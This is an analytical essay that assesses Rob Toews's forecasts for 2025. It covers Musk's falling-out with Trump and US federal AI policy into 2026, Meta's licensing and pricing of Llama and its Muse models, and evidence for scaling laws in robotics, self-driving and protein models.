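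Toews was right about the direction of policy, though. The order states a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation, and a threat to funding can deter a state legislature even without a ban. His mistake matters because he uses the order to show how far policy had gone "in Musk's absence". The order is more limited than he describes, and Trump signed it almost three months after he and Musk had made up.

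### Federal policy in 2026

The hands-off approach weakened in June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a sharp change of course. However, the review is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

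Even so, the change unsettled an industry that had counted on little government interference. Some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

In late September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented this as working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the main goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

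By December 2026, "hands-off" no longer described federal policy well, though it was still more accurate than "regulated". Toews had predicted a hands-off approach "under Trump", without limiting it to 2025. His prediction held for the first year and a half of the term and then became doubtful.

### Would Musk have made a difference?

Toews admits that judging the effects of the break "requires some speculation", but says it is "safe to assume" that it had a meaningful impact. He argues that OpenAI would have received less government support if Musk had stayed influential, because Musk is so hostile to the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also argues that Musk favours strong AI safety regulation and might have pressed for it. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm,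 but the governor vetoed it.

The main objection to both arguments is that Musk was influential from January to May 2025, yet his influence had little visible effect of either kind. On his second day in office, Trump announced Stargate with Altman beside him. Musk said publicly that the backers didn't have the money, but the project went ahead. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order that week. In May the House passed a moratorium that would have blocked state laws like SB 1047. It was part of the bill that Musk would soon attack, but his public attacks were about spending.

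OpenAI's good standing also has other explanations. The company courted the administration throughout the year. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) mocks OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, in which its policy chief, a long-time Democrat, tried hard to sound like a Republican. Trump also had reason to back the leading American AI company, since he had made US technological superiority a priority, as Semafor noted in its review of the year.

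In Toews's defence, outsiders see very little of how a president's friends influence him. Musk may have argued against OpenAI in private, or been too busy with DOGE to use his influence on AI. He might have done more if he had stayed in favour for another seven months. An adviser's main achievement can also be preventing something, such as a contract for a rival, which leaves no public record.

A later episode gives some evidence of how Musk uses his access to Trump. In the summer of 2026 the administration was considering a self-regulatory body for AI, an idea of Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis. The industry-funded body would have set safety standards for high-risk models, much as a similar body does for American stockbrokers. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each argued against it to Trump, and the plan went no further. The three feared it would concentrate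 influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and preferred to keep the existing rules, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

This supports Toews's first argument and undermines his second. Once back in favour, Musk used his access to oppose an arrangement that he thought would help OpenAI. But in doing so he opposed new oversight of AI, the opposite of what Toews had expected. Musk's two positions could be consistent, because someone can support a state safety law and still object to a regulator that his competitors might dominate. His business interests may also have changed since 2024. Still, his support for SB 1047 is a poor guide to the advice he would have given Trump in 2025.

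It is also unclear how much his opposition mattered. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft order for the new body had stalled, but divisions among Trump's own advisers over regulating AI could also explain that. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight, while his AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted as little regulation as possible. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg helped shape the accord that followed. With so many people influencing the policy, removing Musk for a few months in 2025 probably changed it less than Toews assumes.

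"Right" is therefore a generous grade. The falling-out happened and was as messy as Toews predicted, but nearly everyone expected it, so the forecast's value lies mostly in its claim about AI. The evidence for that claim is a plausible but unproven benefit to OpenAI, a brief loss for Tesla's investors, and a federal policy that was in place before the break. "Partial" would be fairer, but Toews grades predictions only as right or wrong, and this one is right only if "meaningful consequences" can include ones nobody has observed.

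## Charging for Llama and scaling laws beyond text

Toews defined his first prediction, that Meta would begin charging for Llama, more strictly. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures posted, he expected Meta to tighten the licence on Llama's weights (its trained parameters) so that companies using them commercially "above a certain scale" would have to pay for access. He specified that Meta would not close the models or charge everyone who used them.

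Since Llama 2 in 2023, that licence has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users when a model comes out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The clause affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals and sets no price. For Toews to be right, Meta would have had to lower the threshold or add a new one, and charge a fee. It did neither in 2025, and released Llama 4 that April with the clause unchanged.

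Meta can also make money from an open model without charging a licence fee. Most businesses don't own the hardware to run a large model, so they pay a cloud company to run it for them. A court filing unsealed in March 2025, in authors' copyright suit against Meta, showed that Meta takes a share of the revenue from some companies that host Llama. On a lenient reading, this might count as charging for Llama, but it was hardly new in 2025, since Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told investors in 2023 that he wanted such a share. The licence hadn't changed either, and a company running Llama on its own machines still owed nothing.

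Meta could also have sold access to Llama on its own servers. In April 2025 it announced a Llama API, which lets developers' programs send requests to the model, but offered it only as a free preview. The remaining option was to stop publishing the weights and sell a closed model. Toews had said he was *not* predicting that, and Meta hadn't done it by the end of the year, so "Wrong" is the correct grade on any of these readings.

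### Why Meta didn't charge in 2025

Toews blames Llama 4's disappointing debut and the arrival of better Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. He doesn't spell out the connection, but a company can only charge for a model that its customers can't easily replace. By 2025 a business that objected to a Llama fee could download a better model from DeepSeek for free, under a licence that allowed almost any use.

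Llama 4 had also damaged Meta's credibility. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to get some of its published benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, spent the next nine months rebuilding the company's methods from scratch. With no new flagship model to sell, Meta was in no position to raise prices during those months.

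### What Meta sells in 2026

The new unit's models are called Muse, and Meta has released some with open weights and kept others closed.

| 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed | Private preview for selected partners |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | $1.25 per million tokens of input, $4.25 per million of output |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Free, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
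| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Not available for download |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Free for many developers; larger hosting companies need a separate agreement |

Quartz (2026) reported that the July release of Muse Spark 1.1 was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Bonggolto (2026) notes in *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way* that Meta had until then mostly relied on open weights and free access for developers. Meta charges by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Processing a million tokens and generating 200,000 costs $2.10, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge for comparable models. When Toews graded the prediction, he mentioned a rumoured Meta model code-named "Avocado", which turned out to be Muse Spark 1.1.

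Up to this point, one could have said that Toews was right about why Meta would charge for its models but not about how. Meta did want revenue from its best models, and Quartz links the July launch to Wall Street pressure over the company's infrastructure spending. But Meta got that revenue by selling a closed model and left Llama unchanged.

Meta's October releases complicate this. The company first launched Muse Wonder (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*), a more advanced model that it is keeping proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of its August model, under a new licence with what Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls "limited commercial terms". Developers can adapt the model or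 build it into their own software without paying, but a company that sells it as a hosted service and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Meta (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*).

This is close to what Toews described in December 2024. The weights are open, most users owe nothing, and the free licence doesn't apply above a commercial threshold. The difference is in who has to negotiate. Toews wrote of companies that *use* the model at scale, but under the Muse licence, a bank with billions in revenue can build Muse Spark Open into its own software for free, while a hosting startup with $21 million in revenue has to negotiate with Meta. In that respect, the licence looks more like a formal version of the old revenue-sharing deals than a fee on large users.

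Meta hasn't published what the hosts pay. The day after the release, five of them were all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, according to the price tracker *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Meta had set the same prices for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Companies hosting an open model usually undercut each other, so Meta's agreements may limit how low they can go, or the hosts may just have copied Meta's price on the first day.

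Meta has somewhat more bargaining power now than it had with Llama 4. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about double the best score Meta listed for another American open model. But on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, three Chinese open models beat its score of 76.4, led by Kimi K3 with 85. A host that dislikes Meta's terms can offer one of those Chinese models instead.

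The original prediction still hasn't come true, even late. Llama 3 and Llama 4 remain on Meta's developer site beside the Muse models, and Meta hasn't added a fee to either. Meta is also still willing to give some models away. Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model for running agents on personal computers, has a base model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as NVIDIA notes. That licence is less restrictive than Llama's. Toews was broadly right about the terms of Meta's eventual licence, but he was ten months early, named the wrong model and was mostly wrong about who would pay.

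### What a scaling law is

Toews's second prediction was that researchers would discover and exploit scaling laws beyond text. In its simplest form, such a law is

L = aC^(−b)

where L is the model's error on data it hasn't seen, C is the computing power used to train it, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. The same form can describe how error falls with the amount of data or the size of the model.

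The exponent b is usually small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI that made the idea famous, reported a value of about 0.05 for language models. With b = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. Large improvements are therefore expensive, but a scaling law lets a company estimate what it will get before it spends the money.

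This is why a fitted law is a much stronger finding than "bigger models did better". Suppose a team trains three models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and measures errors of 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79. These fit the formula with b = 0.05, which predicts 0.71 for a fourth model, and the team can train that model to test the prediction. If the errors had instead been 1.00, 0.89 and 0.88, bigger models would still have done better each time, but the gains would have almost stopped, and a fourth model would probably be a waste of money.

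Even a good fit may fail outside the range of sizes that the team measured. And L is usually the error in predicting something, such as the next word or the next movement of a robot's arm, and a lower error may not correspond to anything a customer wants.

### The evidence Toews cites

For robotics, Toews relies on Generalist AI, a startup founded in 2024. The company's November 2025 blog post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded physical tasks from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, trained them further on particular tasks, such as handling clothes, and measured their error in predicting the next action. The error fell along a fitted curve as the number of recordings grew. Generalist uses these curves to estimate how much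 more data a partner's task will need, which is a good example of *exploiting* a scaling law.

A robot that predicts the next action better won't necessarily fold more shirts. But Generalist's next model, GEN-1, which came out five months later, also brought a large practical gain. With one hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models had managed 64%, according to The Robot Report. This makes it unlikely that the GEN-0 curves measured something irrelevant, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better methods.

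The self-driving evidence is more thorough. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, studied models that predict how everyone on the road will move and plan the car's own path. The models were trained on about 500,000 hours of driving, and their error fell as a power law of computing power. The report also found that as computing power increases, the model should grow about one and a half times as fast as the dataset. Driving also improved with scale in simulations where the car's decisions change what happens next, which is some evidence that lower prediction error leads to better driving.

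Toews quotes the Waymo team's remark that developers can now "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger data and models will improve performance. A curve fitted to smaller models can't provide certainty about much larger ones. But the Waymo result is about the best public evidence available for predicting how models one step up in size will perform.

In biology, the stronger of Toews's two cases is Profluent's 2025 preprint on its ProGen3 protein models. The company used scaling laws to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, then trained models with up to 46 billion parameters on up to 1.5 trillion amino-acid tokens, drawn from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins. It also made some of the generated proteins in a laboratory and found that larger models could produce viable proteins from a wider range of families.

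In its May 2025 paper, Nabla Bio, in which Toews's firm has invested, instead varied the computing power used when *running* the model. Its antibody designs got better when the system could spend longer on each one. Toews says that this work "indicates the presence of scaling laws". Nabla's researchers are more cautious in the passage he quotes, saying they believe that extra computation at this stage "will become" a fundamental scaling law. Toews is using the company's forecast as evidence that his own came true.

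### Does scale keep helping in biology?

Protein models also provide the best evidence against Toews. The ProteinGym benchmark uses laboratory measurements to test whether a model can predict how mutations change a protein's function. Pascal Notin, who led its development, argued in a 2025 essay, *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?*, that scores stop improving somewhere between one and four billion parameters and then tend to get worse. In the ESM-2 family, for example, the 15-billion-parameter model does slightly worse than the 650-million-parameter one. Smaller models do better if they also get information about a protein's structure or its evolutionary relatives.

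This doesn't contradict Profluent's fitted law, because the two measure different things. A protein model learns which sequences are likely to occur in nature, and larger models keep getting better at that. But a sequence can be common for reasons that have little to do with how well the protein works, such as which species biologists have sequenced. A model that captures those patterns more accurately may therefore be worse at predicting function. Profluent found, however, that larger models gain more from further training on laboratory data. So scale may still help in biology, but only in combination with slow and expensive experiments, which is a weaker claim than people usually make about language models.

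It also isn't obvious what to scale in robotics. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control system on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, split almost evenly between humanoids, four-legged and six-legged machines, and it then worked on real robots it had never controlled. They found that adding more kinds of bodies helped it generalise better than adding more data from a few. If that holds widely, 270,000 hours from one kind of robot could be much less useful than the same number spread over many kinds, and a scaling law based only on hours wouldn't account for the difference.

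### Had anyone found these laws before 2025?

In December 2024 Toews wrote that "rigorous evidence of the existence of scaling laws" had not been published for robotics, biology, world models (which predict how an environment will change in response to actions) or web agents. Such evidence had already been published for at least three of the four.

- **Robotics:** In October 2024 Lin, Hu and colleagues posted *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 human demonstrations, ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, and found that performance in new settings followed roughly a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data.
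- **Biology:** Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 protein models for *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), with between 3.5 million and 10.7 billion parameters, and fitted laws for how to divide a budget between model size and data.
- **World models:** Pearce, Rashid and colleagues fitted power laws to models trained on recordings of people playing a video game, in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, a month before Toews's column.

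Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported power laws for images and video in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* in 2020, the same year as the original paper on scaling laws for language.

If the 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues isn't "rigorous" evidence, as Toews could argue, then neither is his main example, Generalist's blog post. Lin and colleagues measured whether real robots succeeded at their tasks and described their methods in a research paper, whereas the blog post reported prediction error. Generalist's dataset was far larger and covered many more tasks, which matters a great deal commercially but doesn't make the evidence more rigorous. The same reasoning applies to Generalist AI's later statement that GEN-0 had shown "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics", though GEN-0 may have been the first to show a scaling law for general-purpose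 pretraining at that size.

Toews's forecast was more accurate in saying that scaling laws would be "exploited" than that they would be "discovered." In 2025 Generalist was using its scaling curves to plan data collection and Profluent was using its own to choose the size of a model, both at a scale well beyond what academic groups could afford. Toews deserves some credit for predicting that companies would start to spend serious money on the idea.

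He also made a bolder prediction in 2024, which he leaves out of his grading, that the "center of activity" for scaling laws would move in 2025 from pretraining language models to these new areas. It did move away from pretraining to some extent, but mostly towards other ways of improving language models, such as reinforcement learning and giving a model more time to reason. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, for example, it described a "scaling ladder" of ever larger models and "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, as Kahn reported. It also said that it could now match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the computing power. In the formula, better methods had lowered a, which at b = 0.05 cuts error by the same 11% as a tenfold increase in C.

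Toews's grade of "Right" is therefore fair if the prediction only requires companies to have used scaling laws outside text. The evidence that they did is good in robotics and driving and mixed in biology. If the prediction is read literally, with "discovered" as a separate condition, it was already partly out of date when he published it.
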